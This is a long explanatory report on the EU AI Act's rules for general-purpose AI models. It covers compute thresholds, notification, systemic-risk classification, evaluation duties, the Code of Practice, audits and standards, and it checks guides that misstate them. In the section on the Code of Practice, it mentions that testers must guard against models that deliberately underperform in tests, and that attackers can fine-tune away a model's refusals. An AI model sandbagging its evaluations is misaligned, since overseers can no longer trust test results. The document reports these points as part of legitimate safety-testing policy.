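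The remark about one-billion-parameter models belongs to 10^23, not to 10^25, where BCLP attached it. The same eight models confirm this, since the most compute-intensive of them used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifteenth of 10^25. *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, an article on the marketing trade site PPC Land, attaches the remark to the right figure.

### Modifying another company's model

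Fine-tuning a model usually does not make a company a provider, which matters to most readers because far more companies adapt models than train them from scratch. The Commission considers a company that modifies another's model to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

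Suppose a company fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own documents. That takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. If the original model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding any private synthetic data, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning. The company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. If the original's total includes the synthetic data, the threshold rises to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

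The Commission wrote that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion and that it is mainly intended for the future. So a guide that warned everyone who fine-tunes a model to prepare for a provider's duties would be badly wrong. The law firms avoided this mistake. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* tells readers that not every modification makes them a provider, and gives the criterion correctly. BCLP and Freshfields did the same, except that BCLP left out the number.

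Companies that neither know nor can estimate the original model's training compute use a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. artificialintelligenceact.eu states the main rule and then lists these two fallback values beneath it, as if they were the thresholds the main rule produces. Using the fallback for the 70-billion-parameter model without synthetic data would put the threshold at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 63 times too low. A company that fine-tuned the model on 100 billion tokens would use 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP and conclude that it had become a provider, when it had used only a fiftieth of the correct threshold. This error at least makes companies too careful.

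The fallback may come up often, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Companies that fine-tune a model through the developer's own online service must also work out who counts as the modifier. The Commission wrote that this depends on the case, and that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. The original developer usually keeps that control in this arrangement.

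If the original model has no systemic risk, a company that crosses the threshold needs documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content only for its modification. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk.

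### When notice is due

The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks at most. The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever is earlier. Because companies reserve chips and plan budgets long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is over 10^25, the two weeks start then.

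Notice can therefore be due well before the model is finished. The cluster of ten thousand H100s described earlier needs about 29 days to reach 10^25. If its owner completed the estimate on the day training began, notice would be due when the total was about half the threshold. Heim and colleagues thought that developers usually become reasonably certain between a few days and three weeks before pre-training, when they have settled the design and committed the hardware.

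A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring, because later work on the model adds to the same total. Heim and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's training compute after pre-training. With the same split, a model that finished pre-training at 8.5 × 10^24 would end up at about 1.06 × 10^25. Generating more text for training could likewise take the 70-billion-parameter model over the threshold, which would give its developer two weeks to notify the European Commission.

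The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider reached it. Providers had until mid-August 2025 to give notice of any such model that they had trained, were training or were planning to train as of 2 August 2025 and meant to release after that date.

The guides are mostly right about the notification deadline, though few give the whole rule. Freshfields explained that notice may be due before training ends but did not mention the two-week limit. artificialintelligenceact.eu includes both points. BCLP gave the deadline correctly but wrote that it applies once it is foreseeable that a model "might have" high-impact capabilities. This is looser than the test in the guidelines, which requires that the provider be able to foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. A cautious reader of BCLP's alert might notify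 too early, which is unlikely to hurt anyone.

### Why counts of models above the threshold differ

Published counts of models over 10^25 FLOP vary widely. Most come from the research group Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of AI models. Its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models, the most recent from about mid-2025, and mentions another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be.

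Tech Jacks Solutions' April brief gives Epoch's count of models above the threshold as 12. In early May, the company's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* gave it as more than 30, called this a 150% increase since late April, and warned that the number of models in the EU's systemic-risk category was growing faster than planned. But developers had announced all 33 models on Epoch's list by mid-2025, so they cannot have crossed the threshold in spring 2026. The two briefs must have used different counts. One possible explanation is that the 33 models come from 12 developers and someone counted companies instead of models. Or Epoch may have published a narrower count in April.

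Even careful counts depend on what the researchers treat as one model and which models they include. Epoch AI does not list fine-tuned versions separately. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), for example, counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 on V3. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were "notable", a category that includes widely used and highly cited models. The Stack, also citing Epoch, reported 201 models above that threshold and another 126 possible ones. These add up to 327, so the 324 and 201 figures probably come from nearly the same set of models, counted with different requirements for certainty.

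Forecasts vary even more. In the JRC study, the projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 models to 2,007.

The estimates for individual models are uncertain too, because many developers disclose neither parameters nor data. In those cases, Epoch often infers the compute from how well a model performs on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put one Llama 3 model at 2.0 × 10^25 when the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24. The April brief nevertheless told compliance teams there was no question that the models on the list triggered the legal presumption.

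Outsiders can also undercount compute because they rarely know how much private synthetic data a developer generated, or with what model. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model published only its size and the amount of training data, an outside estimate would be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would not appear on a list of those above the threshold.

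## Who decides that a model poses systemic risk, and from when do the duties apply?

A model usually enters the AI Act's systemic-risk category automatically, once it meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities. Its provider must recognise this and notify the European Commission. The Commission decides only if the provider contests the classification or fails to give notice, or if the Commission itself wants to add a model to the category. Several guides describe this procedure wrongly, partly because the Act's definition of systemic risk is hard to apply.

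### The definition and its weak points

Article 3(65), which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect on the market can come either from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

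A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which excludes many risks. If only the most advanced models can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, that risk is specific to their capabilities. The risk of bad tax advice is excluded because much weaker chatbots give it too.

The definition is arguably poor. Article 3(64) describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", but doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced or who should measure them. The part about reach doesn't mention harm, so a model could apparently qualify just by being widely used. The definition also fits badly with Article 51, which lets the Commission add a model to the category because its "impact" is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are not. Such a model would be officially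 classified as having systemic risk, although by definition only high-impact capabilities can create that risk. In an early set of questions and answers, the Commission sensibly avoided this problem by departing from Article 3(65) and describing systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact".

Some apparent errors in guides are therefore reasonable readings. Cozen O'Connor defined systemic risk by its market impact and harm and left out the link to high-impact capabilities. This is a mistake under Article 3(65), but a lawyer who had also read Article 51 could easily reach the same definition. WilmerHale wrote that models above 10^25 FLOP "are presumed to carry systemic risk". Article 51(2) presumes only that they have high-impact capabilities, but the Commission simplifies the rule in the same way near the start of its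 own guidelines.

### "High-risk" and the bankers' "systemic risk"

Some guides make a less excusable mistake by confusing systemic risk with the high-risk category, which depends on what a system is for. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Annex III Delay Confirmed*, a 2026 news brief, correctly gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. But its headline describes 12 models as "Already in Scope for December 2027" because they exceed the systemic-risk threshold, and the text refers to "18 months of runway". Training compute does not bring a model under Annex III, and the duties triggered by the threshold have applied to new models since August 2025. A provider that scheduled its first model evaluation based on this brief could be more than two years late.

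In its April brief, Tech Jacks Solutions had linked the same duties to August 2026. That date is also wrong for the duties; it is when the Commission gained the power to enforce them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, did not change how the Act classifies models. A guide can separate the rules for models from the high-risk rules without taking much space. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, covers the Commission's new powers over models in one section and the postponed high-risk dates in another.

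Readers who work in finance may have a third meaning of systemic risk in mind: the danger that one institution's failure spreads and brings down others, as after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. If most European banks bought the same small credit-scoring model and a flaw in it made them all approve the same bad loans, a financial regulator could well call that a systemic risk. Under the AI Act, the scoring system would be high-risk, but the model would not be classed as posing systemic risk because it would not be general-purpose. A guide for banks that used the term without defining it would probably mislead some readers. The EU's Digital Services Act also uses "systemic risks" for a list of harms connected with very large online platforms, so even a specialist in EU technology law has to check which law a sentence is about.

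### Ways into the category

The first route to classification under Article 51 is high-impact capabilities, which a model is presumed to have above the 10^25 threshold. Read literally, the Act also covers a model below the threshold that performs as well as the best ones, and Article 52 would require its provider to notify the Commission. But the European Commission has said in its FAQ that it does not expect providers below 10^25 to notify it or comply with the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. A lawyer who advised such a provider to notify anyway would be following the Act's wording but not the Commission's stated practice.

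The second route is designation by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Cozen O'Connor lists accurately. They include parameter count, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission wrote in its FAQ that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents.

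The Commission can also designate a model because its provider should have given notice and did not. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the page with the current text of the procedure, and the guidelines together give different starting dates and different ways to object:

| How the model enters the category | When the duties start | How the provider can object |
|---|---|---|
| It has high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the condition | By sending arguments with the notice |
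| Its provider failed to give notice, and the Commission designates it | When the model met the condition, so before the decision | Article 52 sets out no procedure |
| The Commission designates it using the Annex XIII criteria | When the Commission informs the provider | By requesting a reassessment, at the earliest six months later |

A provider therefore gains no legal advantage by not notifying the Commission, because its duties have applied all along and the Commission can also fine it for that omission.

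Cozen O'Connor got two parts of this procedure wrong. The firm's article says that an "EU scientific panel" designates models, but the panel can only alert the Commission, which then decides. It also says that a provider notifies the EU "through a designated authority created by each member state", but the notice goes directly to the Commission. The copy on JD Supra is undated, but these are errors whatever its date, because the July 2026 amendment did not change Article 52.

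The error about the panel is probably harmless, since a provider can't do much about either body. The error about the notice could matter, because a provider has at most two weeks to give notice and could miss the deadline if it spent that time looking for the right office in Dublin or Paris. The firm may have been thinking of the "notifying authorities" that member states appoint under the high-risk rules. Those authorities supervise the bodies that carry out conformity assessments and don't handle notices about models.

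### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue in its notice that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics". The European Commission distinguishes two kinds of argument in its guidelines.

The more promising argument is that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the data and the tools the model will use. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also looks at how far the model exceeds the threshold. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on an inefficient training run, and whose model scored well below the leading models on every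 benchmark, would seem to have a good case, but it would have a harder time if it had used 10^26 FLOP.

In the other kind of argument, the provider accepts that the model has high-impact capabilities but denies that they create systemic risk. The Commission gave no example of such an argument that would succeed, but it ruled out the argument that the provider has mitigated the risk or plans to.

There is a good reason not to exempt a model because of its safeguards, even if this can look unfair to a company that has invested heavily in them. Suppose a provider trains its model to refuse questions about building weapons. The model still has the knowledge, and someone may find a way around the refusals, so the provider has to keep testing them. If the refusals exempted the model, the provider would no longer have a legal duty to do so. The European Commission instead lets the provider count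 safeguards towards its duty to mitigate systemic risk. In its FAQ, the Commission answers the question of whether safeguards can exempt a model with "Generally, no", which is slightly softer than a flat no, and explains that a provider can contest the classification if the model would present no systemic risks even without the safeguards.

Before the guidelines came out, a consultancy's paper, *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risks* (Musch, Borrelli and Kerrigan, 2024), advised the opposite. It recommended "Built-in safeguards to prevent misuse" as an argument and suggested that providers submit details of content filters and fail-safes. This reading was defensible in December 2024, because a built-in filter could be seen as one of a model's specific characteristics, but it has contradicted official guidance since July 2025. The paper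 is hosted on Futurium, a discussion platform run by the Commission, so a reader who noticed the official domain could easily think the Commission had approved it.

Musch and colleagues also suggested that a provider whose arguments fail could apply for reassessment after six months. Article 52(5) gives that right only to providers whose models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. The Commission has since said that a decision on a provider's arguments may set conditions for a later reassessment. A second attempt is therefore possible, but a provider shouldn't save its best evidence for it. Much of the paper's other advice is still sound, including its recommendation to document the model's architecture, capabilities and training data.

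A provider that contests the classification has to comply with the duties while it waits for a decision. If the Commission accepts its arguments, the duties end only when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

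### When the duties and the fines began

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could designate models and rule on providers' arguments from the same day. According to the guidelines, it could not take "any enforcement actions" until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission interprets "model" broadly, so it has acknowledged that a "release" today may still benefit from the 2027 date if the provider developed it from an older pre-training run. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this applies, because providers rarely publish which pre-training run a new product comes from. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) correctly reported the Commission's new powers and the maximum fines. However, its headline ends "The grace period is over", although the grace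 period for these older models runs until August 2027.

WilmerHale made a clearer mistake about the first year. Its July 2025 post correctly gives August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, but then says that before that date the Commission "will still be able to enforce" the rules for models if the scientific panel issues a qualified alert. The guidelines, which the post summarises, had ruled this out six days earlier. Article 90, which the firm cited for the claim, did not itself apply until August 2026. WilmerHale may have been thinking of designation, which was possible in the first year. A client who believed the post would have prepared for enforcement too early, which does little harm.

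A Reuters story from 18 July 2025, the day the guidelines came out, contains a more harmful error. In *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, Foo wrote that the Act would apply to such models from 2 August, but that companies had "until August 2 next year to comply". The second date was when enforcement would start. A provider that released a new model in September 2025 and relied on the story could have put off its evaluations for eleven months. It would have been breaking the law, though probably without being penalised, because the Commission had promised to be cooperative in the first year.

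Foo also described systemic-risk models as those with "very advanced computing capabilities". This confuses the computation used to train a model with what the model can do, such as write working malware, which is the Act's concern. The mistake is understandable because the only number in the test is an amount of compute. But it obscures the argument a provider most needs, that a model can take a huge amount of compute to train and still be mediocre. The story's opening also refers to models that the Commission "has determined" to have systemic risks, though a model above the threshold needs no such determination.

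It is less clear whether the story is wrong about fines. It says that businesses face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover, which is the Act's maximum for prohibited practices such as social scoring. The sentence is about violations of the Act in general, so it is not a misstatement, but it gives the wrong figure for the model providers the story is about. Their maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, as WilmerHale correctly reported. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, but a reader of the story would expect up to €140 million.

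The Commission began to use its powers soon after it got them. Its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to a December analysis by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

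In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could restrict or even recall models, and that "The AI Act is fully enforced." *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported the remarks on a German site for people who work with AI, and its introduction says that the Act "gilt voll" (fully applies). That is true for most model providers, whom the spokesperson was asked about, but not for a company that sells hiring software, whose main duties start in December 2027.

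### Has the Commission designated any models?

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission's FAQ and its pages on Articles 51 and 52 do not mention any designated model. A "practice intelligence" web page from June 2026 reports a "Decision 2026/SR-01" naming three models, but no official trace of that decision has been found.

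Models above the threshold enter the category without being designated, so a lack of designations would not mean that the category is empty. The AI Office's extra questions in August went to providers it evidently considers already in the category. Designations may also be slow to come. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that an internal Commission document had given low priority to further rules on the criteria for designating models. The Commission can designate models without those rules, since Annex XIII already contains criteria.

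### The debate over the threshold

The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

Governments and experts have asked for a change to the threshold since at least summer 2025. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. This is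 presumably the review the Commission mentioned on its fact page in May.

Technical progress could justify either raising or lowering the 10^25 FLOP threshold. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to train with that much compute, including some whose models are far from the best. That is a reason to raise the threshold if the category is meant for the most advanced models, as Article 3(64) implies. But if a better training method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can do what previously took 10^25. Anyone who worries about what models can do, regardless of how they rank against each other, would then want a lower threshold. The Act lists both kinds of progress as reasons for an update but does not specify the direction.

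## Which evaluations, audits and certificates does the law require?

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model in the systemic-risk category has four extra duties. It must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Article 55 does not require an outside audit or a certificate, and the July 2026 amendment did not change it.

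Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also conduct and document adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, which means attacking the model as a malicious user would. Because the state of the art changes, a provider can't simply rerun the tests it used two years ago.

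### Duties in the wrong article

Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Systemic Risk* (April 2026), a guide for compliance teams, puts these duties in Article 51, which contains only the rules on classification. The guide also tells companies to check themselves against four headings: adversarial testing, incident reporting, model evaluation and technical documentation. These leave out cybersecurity and the mitigation of systemic risks. The wrong article number would be a minor error by itself, but it makes these omissions harder for readers to spot.

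The guide also says that companies must report serious incidents to the national authority of the country where they operate or are established. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the report goes to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The error matters because a company that relied on the guide would send its report to the wrong place, and the report is due without undue delay. The guide is right that adversarial testing goes beyond ordinary quality assurance and that providers must document their evaluations. A few weeks earlier, Quinn Emanuel had correctly placed the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

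Official pages can also mislead, as the European Commission's short fact page shows. It lists the duties for systemic-risk models as notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. It doesn't mention model evaluation, although a generous reader could count that as part of risk assessment. A guide that copied this list would omit the duty to test the model.

Text presented as a copy of the law is sometimes a paraphrase. One example is the page on Article 55 in INNOQ's AI Act browser, an undated tool from a software consultancy. The passage under the heading "Legal Text" adds "(red-teaming)" after "adversarial testing" and omits the words about state-of-the-art tools. A compliance officer who quoted it in a policy would attribute words to the Act that it does not contain, and would have no reason to suspect the error.

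### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act does not specify which dangers to test for, or how. Most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can sign to show how they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the rules for systemic-risk models in a chapter on safety and security. Signatories must examine at least four risks:

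- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The evaluations must suit the model and the risk, and some of the testing must be open-ended so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. Samwald and colleagues give question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task only as examples.

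A test must also show what the model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities. Suppose a model refuses 19 of 20 hacking tasks and solves the other one. Its 5% success rate would mostly measure refusals. An attacker might fine-tune the refusals away and add better tools, and the model might then solve 12 of the 20 tasks. The Code requires signatories to match, in their tests, the abilities of the attackers they are worried about, so the relevant figure for them is 60%. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, and check how well their safeguards withstand attack.

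Under the Code, testers need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, for example from a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days. The provider then reports the results to the AI Office in a "Model Report", with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

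### Is a benchmark score or a red-team exercise enough?

The April guide from Tech Jacks Solutions describes model evaluation as testing "against state-of-the-art benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and is only one of the methods a provider can use. The guide lists adversarial testing separately, so a reader who did everything on its list would do at least some benchmark testing and some adversarial testing.

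A provider that relied only on a benchmark score would break Article 55, which requires adversarial testing as part of the evaluation. A provider that did only red-teaming would have a better argument that it had complied, because the Act names no other method. But the word "including" before "adversarial testing" suggests that an evaluation should involve more. A signatory to the Code could not make this argument unless its red-teaming was broad enough to meet all the other requirements, which is unlikely for a single exercise.

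Quinn Emanuel listed the evaluation methods in a footnote and clearly attributed them to the Code, so a reader can see that they don't come from the Act.

### Is outside testing compulsory?

The Act does not require outside testing. Recital 114, in its preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. But signatories to the Code have promised to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model, with two exceptions.

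One exception to the outside testing requirement is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one with regard to the risk in question. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there must be no other known reason to think the risk has materially increased. A new flagship model will rarely qualify because flagships usually outscore their predecessors, but a smaller, cheaper version might.

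The other exception applies when a provider starts looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. It can go ahead without one, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

A guide can state the rule and both exceptions correctly in one sentence, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) does for testing before release. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Only the exception for similarly safe models applies here, so a provider that found no evaluator before release would still have to offer this access afterwards.

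Readers of older articles could easily conclude that there are no exceptions. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported on the Code's first draft of November 2024 and quoted a passage that called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The passage did not include the exceptions in the final version, so the quotation was fair at the time. But The Decoder also wrote in a subheading that the AI Office would test the models itself, while the draft named the Office only as one possible tester.

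The Code also does not bind everyone. According to Quinn Emanuel, Meta said it did not intend to sign, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A provider that does not sign can comply by other means, but the European Commission expects it to argue that those means are adequate and will assess its arguments.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance either. Samwald and colleagues wrote that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the European Union noted in its 2026 amendment that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A guide would therefore be wrong to promise signatories a safe harbour.

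Readers can also mistake some of the Code's vocabulary for an audit requirement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) lists "risk assurance" among four responsibilities that providers must allocate. The commitment is about who at the provider is responsible for managing risk, but an accountant might take "assurance" to mean an outside audit. The report's summary also says the Code "requires" the measure of providers, without adding that only signatories have promised to follow it.

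### California and New York

Neither state requires outside audits in its law on frontier models. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

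SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that promises outside testing in its framework and then skips it has broken the law, even though the law did not require it to make that promise. A comparison table with a single "no" under "audit" would leave out this obligation.

New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and the act also relies on disclosure instead of audits. A separate law requires bias audits for hiring tools in New York City.

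A guide to an earlier bill or draft could correctly have said that it would require audits. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual independent audits from 2026. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill that September. An early version of the RAISE Act also included annual audits. If a law firm had told Californian developers in August 2025 that SB 53 would make them hire an auditor, its alert would be outdated today but would have been accurate when written, unless it described the bill as already law.

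### Conformity assessment

Readers who have heard that the EU requires certificates for AI are probably thinking of the rules for high-risk systems, which have a different procedure:

| | Model evaluation | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems |
| Subject of the test | The model's capabilities and behaviour, and the strength of its safeguards | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight |
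| Tester | The provider and, under the Code, usually outside evaluators too | The provider for most uses, an outside body for some |
| Timing | Under the Code, throughout the model's life, with a full assessment before release | Before release, and again after a substantial modification |
| Resulting document | A record of the tests and, under the Code, a Model Report | An EU declaration of conformity, plus a certificate if an outside body did the assessment |

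The provider of a CV-sorting system assesses its own product, signs the declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No outside body has to assess the system first. A guide that told every provider of a high-risk system to book an external assessment would therefore be wrong for most of the uses in Annex III.

Among those uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body. According to Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, a copy of the 2024 text, the provider of such a system can choose whether to use a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, the official technical standards that support the Act. Otherwise, it has to use one.

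AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure for that product. The European Union's 2026 amendment clarified that putting high-risk AI into a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. If product law lets a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product, the manufacturer can still do so, but it must also apply harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute, covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

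### Does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate prove compliance?

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor checks the organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures, and a certification body then issues a certificate. The certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act, though customers and boards like to see one and it could easily be mistaken for proof.

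An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove compliance with the EU AI Act, because the standard is not harmonised under the Act. A standard is harmonised if a European standards body wrote it at the Commission's request and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Only harmonised standards give providers that follow them a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities presume they meet the requirements the standard covers. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide last updated in May, gets this right. It lists ISO/IEC 42001 among international standards that can help with compliance, but adds that none of them "is sufficient on its own" and that the Act prevails where a standard is less demanding.

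Since that guide came out, the EU has gained its first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced it on 19 October. According to the summary on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page, the standard is mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market.

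Even EN 18286 covers only part of the law. When the standard was still a draft, Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it was meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The rules on data quality, accuracy and human oversight are in other articles, so a company could follow EN 18286 fully and still sell a CV-sorting system with poor training data.

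This affects the choice of assessor, because biometric providers can avoid a notified body only if they apply harmonised standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and Article 17 is not among them. If nothing changed after October 2026, a biometric provider would need a notified body when the rules start to apply in December 2027, unless the Commission adopted common specifications. More standards will probably arrive before then, but their progress is hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more open.

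None of this gives the provider of a general-purpose model a certificate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards says that the harmonised standards under development cover the requirements for high-risk systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may show that a developer has a sensible procedure for approving a model's release, but the auditor who issues it does not find out whether the model can write working malware, which is the kind of question an evaluation under Article 55 has to answer.

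### Advice that goes further than the law

A consultant who tells a client to hire outside testers and get the certificate, even if the law doesn't require either, may be giving good advice. Outside testers can find problems that a developer's own staff missed or preferred not to see. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has already assigned responsibilities and written down procedures, and can reuse much of that work for Article 17. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that the Code may indicate the practices that will shape expectations of AI developers worldwide, so following it early may save a company trouble later. Quinn Emanuel expects the Commission to look harder at providers that don't sign the Code, and notes that commitments under it may reduce a fine. A provider that doesn't sign could sensibly hire an outside evaluator so that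 it has convincing evidence to show.

The client still needs to know what the law requires and what is only advice, because its money and time are limited. Suppose a start-up with a systemic-risk model can afford either the optional certificate or a month of the proper evaluation that the law requires this year. If its guide presents both as compulsory, it may well buy the certificate and skip the evaluation, because a certificate is easier to order and looks better on a website.

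The exceptions matter for the same reason. A signatory that believes outside testing is always compulsory, and cannot find an evaluator, might delay a release for months, or ignore the rule and release the model without allowing for the missing test. If it knew about the exception, it would document its search, account for the extra uncertainty and decide whether to release.

Clear labels also make a guide easier to update. When California's legislators removed the audits from SB 53, a company whose checklist just said "annual audit" had to find out again where the item came from. If the company had marked it "proposed", it would have known to delete it. Chambers makes the distinction in one phrase, describing the international standards as "compliance tools rather than legal obligations".

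## How do errors get into guides and stay there?

Many errors in guides to the AI Act have little to do with misunderstanding the law. Some start in official documents or in drafts that later changed. Others appear when the law changes and nobody updates the guide, or remain in copies after someone corrects the original. It is often possible to trace how an error arose, but much harder to show why nobody prevented it.

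### Mistakes in the official text

In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission defined "training compute" in paragraph 118 but twice referred readers to paragraph 115, which is about enforcement. Automatic numbering almost certainly caused this. In three places, part of a bulleted list got a paragraph number by accident (21, 42 and 59), and each raised the number of every later paragraph by one. The cross-references fit this explanation. Those to paragraphs 16 and 17, which come before the first accidental number, are correct. One in paragraph 28 refers to paragraph 28 instead of 29, and those to paragraphs 60, 115 and 116 should be to 63, 118 and 119.

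A footnote in the Commission's guidelines places the 10^25 threshold in Article 52(1), which is about notifying the Commission, instead of Article 51(2). Numbering doesn't explain this error. The guidelines cite the right article many times elsewhere, so a careful reader would notice it. The Commission's web page on how providers submit documents seems to contain a similar error. It lists notifications under "Art 51(2) and 52(2)", but the duty to notify is in Article 52(1), and Article 52(2) is about contesting the classification.

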